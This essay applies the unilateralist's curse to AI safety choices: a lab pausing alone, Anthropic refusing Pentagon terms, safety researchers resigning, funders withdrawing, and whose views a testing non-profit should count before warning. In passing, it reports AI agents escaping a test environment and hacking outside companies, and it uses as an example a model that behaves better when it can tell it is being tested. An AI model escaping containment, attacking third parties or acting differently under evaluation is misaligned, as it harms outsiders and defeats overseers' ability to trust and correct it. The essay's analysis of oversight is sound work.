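An actor considering refusal can ask what would happen to the initiative without her. If it would stop, she is in the position of the lone pessimist and should take her colleagues' approval into account before she blocks it. If a substitute would do much the same job, her refusal changes little, whether or not she is right. If the substitute would be less careful or less able, refusing can make things worse even when she is right that the initiative is harmful.

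Write $v$ for the value of the initiative if she takes part, $w$ for its value if a substitute does, and $s$ for the chance that a substitute appears. Taking part is worth $v$ and refusing is worth $sw$ on average, so refusing is better when

$$s\,w > v.$$

If nobody could replace her, $s$ is zero and she should refuse whenever $v$ is negative, as in the earlier model. If the initiative is worth −1 with her and −2 with a careless substitute, refusing helps only if the chance of a substitute is below one half. If the initiative is worth +1 and there is a 90% chance of an equally good substitute, a mistaken refusal loses 0.1 on average, compared with 1 if nobody could replace her.

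Substitutes weaken the reversed curse for whole groups too. Without substitutes, a good initiative of value +1 that needs five actors fails 58% of the time. If each refuser has a 50% chance of being replaced by someone equally good, the failure rate falls to 34%, and if the chance is 90%, it falls to 8%.

$s$ and $w$ are also estimates, and people have motives to get them wrong. Someone who wants the job can tell herself that a worse person would otherwise take it, while someone who wants to refuse can imagine that the project couldn't go ahead without her.

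### A company that pauses alone

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the pace of development of the most capable AI systems. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that society might need a way to buy time, but that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing frontier development as a whole, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text and lists signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

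Company leaders had been making similar statements for months. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow development without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that no one company should decide the pace of AI. This argument is about who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if a single company could stop everyone.

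The claim that no laboratory can slow down alone is not literally true. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A later Axios article, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, describes a pause in parts of OpenAI's frontier development, and by then the company had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A company can evidently pause some of its work for a short time when it has an urgent reason, but it can't stop frontier development across the industry by itself.

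A company that pauses alone can't stop frontier AI development, because its rivals carry on. The reversed curse therefore doesn't apply, and the dispute is over whether those rivals would handle the technology less responsibly than the company that paused.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry needs but declines to commit to following them alone.

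Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised more. Earlier versions of its policy required it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It at first covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic later widened it to cover cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. People still disagree about how firm the promise was. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

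The July 2026 version retains two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

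These promises fit the three-way test well. When Anthropic is far ahead, its delay holds back the frontier. When its rivals are careful, a delay doesn't let a less careful company take the lead, and Anthropic's own model would be the greater risk. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay when rivals are both close and careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. The promises' weakness is that they require evidence Anthropic may often lack, because companies don't show each other their best unreleased systems. If Anthropic can't tell which situation it is in, neither promise takes effect.

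The size of a company's lead also limits how much it can directly delay the frontier by pausing alone. If a company is two months ahead and pauses for six, the frontier is delayed by about two months, and a rival leads for the remaining four. The delay could be longer if the rival has been copying the leader's ideas. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, warns companies against assuming that a competitor close behind could overtake them, since it may have got that close by copying.

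The case for pausing alone depends mostly on its indirect effects. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* describes the company stopping for three months, putting all its resources into safety, letting outsiders verify this and asking its rivals to join. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under great pressure to do so, because their leaders have said they would stop if others did. Companies further behind couldn't catch up much in three months. The essay's evidence is from April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model that was unusually good at hacking and the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. This suggests that officials notice when a company gives up revenue, but it isn't evidence that competitors stop.

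Suppose other companies follow with probability $p$, which would bring a gain of $B$, and that being overtaken costs $C$ if they don't. Pausing alone is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a general pause would be worth nine times what the company stands to lose, a chance of a cascade just over 10% is enough. If the two are equal, the chance must be above 50%. A commenter on the essay puts the chance very low and adds that a company can make this move only once. The reply is that $C$ is small, because whoever leads will solve alignment if it turns out to be easy, and if it's extremely hard, it makes no difference which company fails. But this leaves out the case where a careful developer would succeed and a careless one wouldn't, in which $C$ could be enormous.

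Williams and Freund also think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They think a published report admitting to unacceptable risk would get less of a reaction. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. A company that pauses would probably also need to explain why. If it can't show its rivals what alarmed it, they may conclude that it has made a business mistake and carry on with their own work.

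### Disagreement and rivalry

Two companies can keep building a dangerous system for different reasons. One may think the system is safe. The other may think it is dangerous but expect its rival to build it anyway, which puts it in a race. The unilateralist's curse describes only the first company's problem, in which actors want the same outcome but judge the system's safety differently.

An example shows why the remedies differ. Two companies agree on every fact, including that a joint pause would be best for both. The table gives the value of each combination of choices to one company.

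| | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 | 0 |
| It continues | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by 1 if it continues, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 1 each, when they would get 3 each if both paused. Comparing estimates wouldn't help, because they already agree. Even if they voted unanimously to pause, each would still be tempted to break the agreement. A penalty larger than 1 for continuing would remove the temptation. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be larger than 2.

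This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios describes the AI companies' position that way. Anthropic describes its own position a little differently. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Taken at face value, that means it would rather join a general pause than race ahead alone, as if the 4 in the table were a 2. Such a company would pause without the threat of a penalty if it knew that the others had stopped. But it can't be sure that its rivals feel the same way, and Anthropic says the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, because whoever continues could inherit the lead.

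Enforcement can hold companies to a common decision, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about the danger. The four developers who put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 90% need to see each other's evidence and, if they still disagree, to have a way to reach a common decision.

Whether a company would go ahead if it knew for certain that every rival had stopped gives some idea of which problem it has. If it would go ahead because it thinks the system is safe, its rivals should show it their evidence. If it would go ahead in order to win, only a penalty is likely to stop it. If it wouldn't go ahead, verifying that its rivals have stopped might be enough.

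Real companies usually have some of each problem. Saunders defines racing as doing something otherwise bad because the world is better off if you win than if someone else does. That belief is an estimate. If four companies each believe the world is safest with them in front, at least three are wrong, and an independent comparison of their safety practices might persuade one or two of them that they are.

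"Pacing the Frontier" suggests that rivalry is a large part of the problem, since people at competing companies signed the same description of it. But the agreement may be limited. By one count, signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Thezvi, who supports the letter, says it is deliberately ambiguous about the risks so that people with different views could sign. They could easily disagree about whether to slow down in a particular month, and the ordinary curse would then apply again.

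### Joining and leaving an agreement

One refusal might spoil a joint pause. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. If that were true, an honest mistake by any one of them would defeat the moratorium. If the parties were as accurate as the actors in the earlier model, a worthwhile pause that needed ten of them to comply would fail 82% of the time.

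A pause probably doesn't need every firm to agree, because a firm can undermine it only if it could reach the frontier before the pause ends. A firm that is a year behind could undermine a two-year pause but not a three-month one, so a longer pause needs more parties. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. An agreement that needs only two parties of the same accuracy fails 29% of the time.

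Actors may refuse to pause even when they haven't misjudged the danger. The Internet Governance Project doubts that the United States, China, Russia and other powers would trust each other enough to stop, or let foreign inspectors examine their most advanced hardware and software. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026 that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A government that stays out for these reasons may agree with the others about the danger, so asking what their views reveal, as the lone pessimist does with her colleagues' approval, would do little to change its mind. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent competing companies from coordinating a pause even if they agree about the danger.

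One member's withdrawal can end an agreement or hardly affect it. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, as proof that rivals can build systems for verifying restraint. The treaty effectively had two parties, and it ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. The Paris climate agreement took effect once at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. No single country could block it, and it stayed in force after an American withdrawal in 2020. An AI pause could have a similar threshold for taking effect, though that wouldn't stop an outsider from taking the lead.

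Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what lifts it and who decides. The curse affects who should decide. If all the parties must agree to resume, the most fearful can prolong the pause after it should have ended. If any one party may end the pause, the boldest can restart too early. A majority vote makes both mistakes much rarer. Because restarting too early could be catastrophic, five parties might do better still to require four votes to resume, though this would mean more needless waiting.

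### Refusing a customer

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, to allow any lawful use of its AI model, Claude. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply Claude to the department. It ruled out two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. The department said it had no plans for either use but would accept no limits beyond those in US law.

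Anthropic could see that the military had a substitute for its models. On 23 February, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed that the military could use its model, Grok, in classified systems for "all lawful uses", according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*. The next day, Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to relax its limits. Anthropic declined, and that Friday the government designated it a "supply chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its models. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified systems, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

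So Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the department from using AI. The situation was closer to the original curse, since the department needed only one willing supplier. If supplying the military without further limits was harmful, the more cautious companies couldn't prevent that harm by refusing.

It is less clear whether the work ended up in worse hands. Altman said OpenAI's agreement reflected its own bans on domestic mass surveillance and requirement that humans take responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. On paper, those limits resemble the ones Anthropic had asked for. *Pentagon Labels Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* reports that OpenAI later revised the deal after a consumer backlash in which ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have affected the terms OpenAI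 accepted, by drawing public attention to them. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell what OpenAI would have signed if Anthropic had given way quietly.

Replacing Claude also took time. The technical change takes minutes, but retraining the people who relied on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and the department allowed six months. A supplier that is hard to replace within weeks can lose its leverage within a year. Anthropic gave up whatever leverage it had by promising to help with a smooth transition, which also avoided disrupting military operations already under way.

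Refusing had serious consequences for Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California found the government's designation of the company as a supply chain risk illegal and retaliatory. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon continue removing Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. If suppliers expect such treatment, fewer will refuse, and some will agree even though they think they should refuse. The department would then learn less from a supplier's agreement.

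Anthropic said that it could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's demand. Reasons of that kind need not depend on outcomes. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. George thinks such work is wrong, but if he turns it down, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research along faster. By the formula above, George should therefore accept. Williams objected that this ignores what George himself does with his life, which George may reasonably care about.

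The unilateralist's curse can't settle that argument, because it concerns errors in predicting what is good for everyone. It can still apply to part of a conscientious refusal. If an engineer refuses to build an autonomous weapon because she expects it to kill the wrong people, and equally well-informed colleagues expect otherwise, she has some reason to doubt her prediction. But if she would refuse to build even one that worked perfectly, her reason doesn't depend on their forecasts. She may still owe an explanation to anyone her refusal leaves worse off, particularly if nobody can replace her.

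### Safety staff who leave

In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly towards AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. They seem to have disagreed less about the risk than about whether working at Anthropic helps.

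A safety researcher's resignation affects at least two initiatives. It has almost no chance of stopping the company's effort to build more powerful AI, but she may be much harder to replace in the safety work.

A company rushing to develop AI might have about a thousand researchers, of whom only ten take seriously the danger that an AI system could deceive its developers. The ten have little influence, so they can install only safeguards that are cheap and cause their colleagues little trouble. They could monitor how the company uses its own models, collect evidence of risky behaviour, and do some alignment research. If one of them resigns, the company probably won't look for a replacement with the same worries, and if all ten resign, the work stops. Such people may be more useful there than at a company with hundreds of safety researchers, where others would do most of this work without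 them.

Sceptics doubt that ten people could achieve much. If they are right, little would stop when the ten left. The ten make up 1% of the researchers, and estimates of the share of computing power they could obtain range from 0.3% to 3%. Safeguards are also hard to introduce, because almost any useful one makes somebody's work harder and nobody wants to risk breaking the complicated software that large companies run on. One of the few measures that sceptics consider practical is checking the company's use of its models after the fact, which delays nobody.

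If the group's work is valuable, the number of people needed to keep it going matters, as it did in the earlier model. Suppose each of the ten has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to leave. Work that needs all ten then has an 82% chance of collapsing, compared with 6% for work that seven can keep going. Real departures are less independent than this, because colleagues react to the same events and each resignation makes the job lonelier for the rest.

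The people who leave over safety are also likely to be the most worried. Suppose the ten make independent, unbiased estimates of the danger and the three with the highest estimates resign. The average of the remaining seven estimates is then too low by nearly half the standard deviation of the errors. The company loses three researchers, and those who stay give it a more reassuring estimate of the danger.

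Saunders says that when OpenAI was drafting rules for dangerous models, he and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release any system in the two highest risk categories unless the company could first reduce the risk. OpenAI adopted the commitment, so a few employees did influence its rules. He later felt that those in charge were ignoring his proposals, and after the board struggle in November 2023 he lost confidence that anyone could hold them to account. Many or all of those who had spoken up in the discussion about the rules have since left.

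Saunders lists warning signs that a person can no longer live up to her own principles, such as being kept in the dark or watching bad decisions go uncorrected, and suggests that leaving is then the safest default. He means safest for someone who distrusts her own judgement, since he thinks that people who have worked hard on building something and making it safe can't be relied on to think critically about its dangers. An employee who stays because she believes she is indispensable may be making this mistake. But leaving does more to keep her from being complicit than to protect other people from the company, and if she was one of the last people checking its models, the checking may end when she goes.

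A departure can also inform outsiders if the person who leaves speaks publicly. Saunders had planned to leave quietly to avoid causing trouble for those who stayed. He then lost his remaining trust in OpenAI when he learned that, under its exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI has since moved away from these agreements. Many other people who leave over safety say little in public, and some leave mainly because they were unhappy or expected to do better research elsewhere. Outsiders therefore can't assume that every resignation is a protest, or that a quiet one means nothing was wrong.

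### When the main funder withdraws

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has been the largest donor to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. In 2024 it decided to stop funding several areas, including digital minds, the field Saad's ten organisations work in. A funder that large can come close to having a veto. If one donor supplies 80% of a field's money and leaves, the field's funding falls to a fifth unless other donors give more. Some organisations will find support elsewhere, but those too large for the remaining donors to fund may close.

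The reversed curse is therefore a real concern for a dominant funder. The foundation's single judgement replaces those that several independent funders would have made, and if it is wrong, few others can make up for it. The foundation can reduce the danger by giving two years' notice, so that other donors have time to organise and a substitute is more likely. It can also explain why it is leaving, since other donors are likely to underfund a field if they take the exit as an expert verdict against it. Moskovitz attributed the decision partly to limits on his attention and reputation, which have little bearing on whether the work was worth doing.

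With many small funders, the danger is instead that a harmful project gets funded, because the applicant can go from one funder to the next until one agrees. If there are ten funders, each as accurate as the actors in the earlier model, such a project gets funded 82% of the time. Rejections without reasons make this worse, because the applicant may assume the funder just had better uses for the money. Funders can tell applicants when they think a project might do harm, and agree not to support projects that most of them consider harmful. Each can still back projects that the others find merely unpromising, since a mistake there wastes little more than the grant.

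## Whose judgement an AI safety actor should defer to

Advice to defer to the group means little unless it specifies which group. A funder can ask other funders about a grant, but academics or the people the project is supposed to help might give a different answer.

Suppose a small non-profit that tests AI models finds signs that a company's new model behaves better when it can tell someone is testing it, and drafts a public warning. The warning might push the company to fix the problem, or it might be a false alarm that makes people take the next warning less seriously. Nine other safety groups have tested the same model and could publish something similar. The non-profit knows about the unilateralist's curse and wants to follow the majority view, so it has to decide whose views to count.

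### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose voting norms that count only those able to undertake the initiative, here the ten groups. If six of the groups, including the non-profit, favour publishing and four oppose it, the non-profit should publish under these norms.

Bostrom and colleagues object that some people are unable to act only because they once judged that kind of action harmful and never acquired the means. Suppose five more safety groups decided years ago not to test companies' models because they thought public criticism would make the companies more secretive. They can't publish a warning now, but their earlier decision reflects an opinion on whether to publish one. Counting them would turn a six-to-four vote for publishing into a nine-to-six vote against.

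The skew can also run the other way. If the company chose which outsiders could test its model, it may have preferred groups unlikely to embarrass it. The ten would then be unusually reluctant to publish, and the critics the company kept out would have voted to publish.

There is also a case for denying a vote to some people who can act. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out the same geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants a vote but will go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair for the fifth to influence the others without giving anything up, and excluding it might encourage nations to abide by such votes. If two of the six groups in favour of the warning would publish regardless, excluding them leaves a tie at four to four, though those two could still publish.

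The vote could instead include everyone competent to judge the initiative, or everyone it would affect. In another of the paper's cases, two of the three actors able to carry out an initiative favour it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. Including competent outsiders addresses the curse by making the group more likely to judge correctly. People who bear the consequences may deserve a say even if their judgement is no better, and even if the curse didn't exist.

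Outsiders can't always vote, because telling them a secret may amount to publishing it. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining that other people knew the secret and asking whether most of them would want it released in the actual world, where it is still secret. The non-profit might need to do this if its warning explained how to get round the model's safeguards. But whoever imagines the vote already has an opinion and may overestimate how many people share it. Showing a few real outsiders a version of the warning that leaves out the method would probably be more reliable.

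The working paper also warns that deference can strengthen groups that are already powerful. Its example is a mafia cartel that any one boss could destroy by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss leaves as soon as he wants to, without consulting the others. Similarly, AI companies could defer to their peers by agreeing to disclose a danger common to their models only when most of them approved. The public might then learn less than if each company decided alone.

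Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. A reason they give for counting only those able to act is that such people are often fairly easy to identify.

### Safety groups, company staff and the public

Surveys give some idea of how different electorates might vote on the non-profit's warning, though none of them asked about a case like it.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. They put advocacy and policy near the top of the kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. In their memos for the summit, they also widely agreed that companies' voluntary safety commitments needed independent oversight and more transparency. They would probably support public warnings in general, but they could still think that a particular warning rests on too little evidence, or that another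 group should check the result behind it first.

The company's own staff know the model best, but it is harder to tell how they would vote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees signed the July letter on slowing AI development, but they are a self-selected minority. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has been running an anonymous survey of staff at six leading developers, which may eventually give a better picture. Even so, a vote alone wouldn't reveal whether staff opposed the warning because they knew the non-profit's test was flawed or because they owned shares in the company.

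If AI researchers in general are the ones voting, the result may depend on how the non-profit words its warning. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes an analysis of thousands of survey responses, in which researchers' worries were more varied and immediate than human extinction. They might therefore support a warning that the model deceives its testers but reject one that presents the same finding as a step towards extinction.

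The public would probably want to know. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults, 89% supported making AI companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

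These answers concern what companies and governments should do, so they don't show that people want outsiders to announce every worrying result. When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, US adults ranked scientific organisations and national regulators above technology companies when asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Deferring to the public may therefore mean that the non-profit should consult scientists.

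The ten groups favour publishing, fifteen groups oppose it, the company's staff might vote either way, and the public is probably in favour. If a non-profit can choose its electorate after learning how each one would vote, it can get whichever answer it wants. It should choose the people most likely to be right before it learns how they would vote. For a technical finding, that probably means competent testers, including some who dislike public warnings, rather than everyone the model might affect. If the question were how much risk the public should have to accept, the case for a public vote would be much stronger.

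### When judges make the same mistakes

A vote among competent people is worth less than it seems if they all tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of $N$ judges makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(N-1)\rho)}{N}.$$

The average of $n$ independent judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

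$$n = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler with measuring dependence, in 1985, by how many independent judges a group is worth. If the correlation $\rho$ between judges is 0.5, ten judges are worth only 1.8 independent ones. The value of a larger group approaches a limit of $1/\rho$, a result also found in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), so even a thousand judges with the same correlation are worth less than two independent ones.

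Shared errors also weaken the curse, but not by the same amount. The table applies the earlier model to the ten groups. It assumes that their errors are normally distributed and that the warning would do harm, with a value of −1.

| Correlation between errors | Independent judges the ten are worth | Average of all ten estimates favours the harmful warning | At least one of the ten naively publishes it |
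|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 3% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 9% | 54% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the ten groups provide less evidence than two independent judges would, but the risk of a mistaken warning is still as high as it would be with four or five independent groups. Consulting everyone is still much better than letting any group publish on its own, though correlation reduces its advantage. A group that relies on its peers' agreement will be wrong far more often than it expects.

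A commenter on *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* says its results go "out the window" if people's errors aren't independent. The exact numbers would change, but the reasoning still holds. The non-profit should raise its threshold for publishing, but the more it thinks the groups' errors overlap, the smaller the increase should be. If all ten groups would always make the same mistake, it should leave its threshold at zero.

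Nobody can look up how correlated safety groups' errors are, but researchers have measured this for AI models used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten combinations of model and prompt decide which of two answers was better. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models were right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56 even though they came from different companies.

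Hossain and colleagues also found that a panel of six leading models was worth 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker models doubled this to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was slightly more accurate than the original panel's, but less accurate than a vote of the three best models alone. People may differ from AI models here, but the result suggests that the non-profit should look for reviewers who think differently from its usual advisers, without assuming that every outsider will improve the decision.

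Unanimity is particularly misleading when advisers share errors. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong about once in 20 million cases. In simulations reported in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a correlation of 0.2 raised this to about once in 2,000, and a correlation of 0.5 to about once in 67.

Judges can make the same mistakes without copying each other. In Broomell and Budescu's model, how much judges agree depends largely on whether the pieces of information they use tend to point the same way. If all ten safety groups rely on the company's description of its model and on similar tests, they will often agree even if they never speak.

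Sometimes, though, people just copy someone else's judgement. Imagine that 90% of a population belong to one religion and take their view of some question from the same guru. The other 10% belong to various religions, follow various teachers, and all think the guru is wrong. By a simple head count, anyone who acts on the guru's view has the group's support and anyone who acts against it is a unilateralist, even though the 90% have contributed only one judgement between them.

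Suppose eight of the ten safety groups had opposed the warning and two had favoured it, each with an 80% chance of being right. If they had judged independently, the odds would be about 4,000 to one against publishing. If the eight had all taken their view from one respected researcher, they would count as one vote against two, and the odds would be four to one for publishing.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman has argued on similar grounds that a novice shouldn't just count experts. *When experts disagree* (2006) agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's general principle about opinions that aren't independent. The followers' support seems to add evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the researcher when she is right than when she is wrong. It does if they check her reasoning and sometimes object, but not if they would have agreed with her either way.

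People in AI safety disagree about whether their field has this problem. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by central figures, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The commenter guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed several groups with different outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. The non-profit would learn more from one critic in each of these groups than from ten more attendees of the same summit.

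Deference makes this problem worse. Agreement among people who usually disagree is strong evidence, but only if they work out their own views first. If the non-profit's staff feel pressure to think what the field thinks, their vote will add little evidence when someone else asks for it.

### What other people's silence means

The non-profit may not be able to hold a vote. It might know only that nine other groups have tested the model and published nothing. Holding back on that basis means counting their silence as nine votes against publishing, but the groups may have stayed silent for other reasons. Some may have run different tests and missed the behaviour. Others may have noticed it but lack the staff to write it up, or a lawyer to check what their agreement with the company allows. Some may be waiting to see what everyone else does.

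These possibilities greatly affect the calculation. Suppose the warning was initially as likely to do good as harm. Each group that considers publishing it judges correctly 80% of the time whether it would do good, and publishes if it favours the warning. The non-profit favours the warning. If all nine other groups considered publishing and kept quiet, the probability that the warning would do good is about one in 65,000. If they kept quiet but each had only a one-in-four chance of having considered it, the probability is 46%. With a one-in-ten chance, it is 69%.

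Deference can also make a few judgements look like many. Suppose two groups examined the finding and decided against a warning, and the other seven stayed quiet because those two had. The non-profit sees nine silent groups, but only the first two groups' silence is informative, and the chance that the warning would do good is 20%. If the non-profit also keeps quiet, the next group to find the behaviour will see ten silent groups and may be even more reluctant to issue a warning, although nobody has learned anything new.

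The non-profit can often find out what the silence means by asking each group whether it saw the behaviour and whether it decided against publishing for a reason that applies to everyone. A group's silence should count for nothing if it never ran the test. If it ran the test again and the effect disappeared, that should count for more than several votes.

Silence from inside the companies is even harder to interpret. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a proposal for researchers to pledge a conditional pause, suggests that when the people who know the technology best keep working on it, the public may wrongly infer that the risks are modest. Researchers may keep working for many reasons, and those who want to object may find it difficult. AIWI cites a claim that OpenAI's old exit agreements, which Saunders criticised, had bound more than 500 former employees. The Information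 reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. AIWI's collection of cases from AI and other large technology companies contains 16 anonymous reports and only six from people who gave their names.

### Whether everyone wants the same thing

Where actors don't share a goal, another actor's choice may say more about its interests than about the common good.

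The company that built the model could also publish the warning, and it has probably studied the model more closely than anyone else. But it might keep quiet even if the warning was justified, because publishing could drive away customers. If an actor would make the same choice whether the warning was right or wrong, that choice provides no evidence about the warning. A rival company's decision to publicise the problem would be almost as hard to interpret, since the rival would gain from the publicity. The same applies to the decision of a politician who had already promised to oppose, or to introduce, new rules for AI.

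A company's decision to keep building AI can be as uninformative about the risk as a decision to hold back. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior employees are the most concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reports. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave them a further reason to continue. If Marks is right, a safety group shouldn't take a company's decision to continue as a judgement that continuing is safe.

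The public already seems to discount companies' views in this way. In Verasight's poll, 43% said the AI industry's proposals for regulating itself were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were mainly to protect the public.

Evidence from an interested party is much stronger when it goes against that party's interests. If the company's engineers confirmed the non-profit's finding, that should count for more than another safety group's agreement. A company can also be both selfish and mistaken. According to the 2013 working paper, a selfish actor can harm others either by correctly pursuing interests that conflict with the common good or by overestimating what it will gain.

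The best argument for applying the curse within AI safety is that people in the field share goals more than most people do. Many joined because they had similar ideas of what would be good for the world, which wasn't true of Ellsberg and the officials who had worked on the Vietnam War. If a non-profit wants to publish a warning and nine safety groups examine it and think it would do harm, the non-profit can't dismiss them as easily as it could dismiss nine companies.

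This defence seems right but incomplete, because safety groups share goals only to some degree. They compete for the same donors and staff, and the non-profit would gain attention from a dramatic warning. They also differ slightly on the outcome they want to avoid. The summit survey asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Much of that spread reflects disagreement about facts, but some respondents said a future in which human values still shaped events wouldn't count as disempowerment, even if humans had lost direct control.

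People who join a field because they share its goals tend to share beliefs too. The non-profit can therefore trust the motives of other safety groups most, but those groups may also be the most likely to repeat its mistakes. Outsiders are more likely to make different mistakes, but also more likely to have different goals. The most useful reviewer may be somebody who cares about the same risks but has long disagreed with the non-profit about how to reduce them.

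### Who decides when cautious groups abstain

Suppose the non-profit can't settle on a group to consult and decides to abstain. That leaves the decision to whoever is still willing to act, and they can make it before anybody finds a better method.

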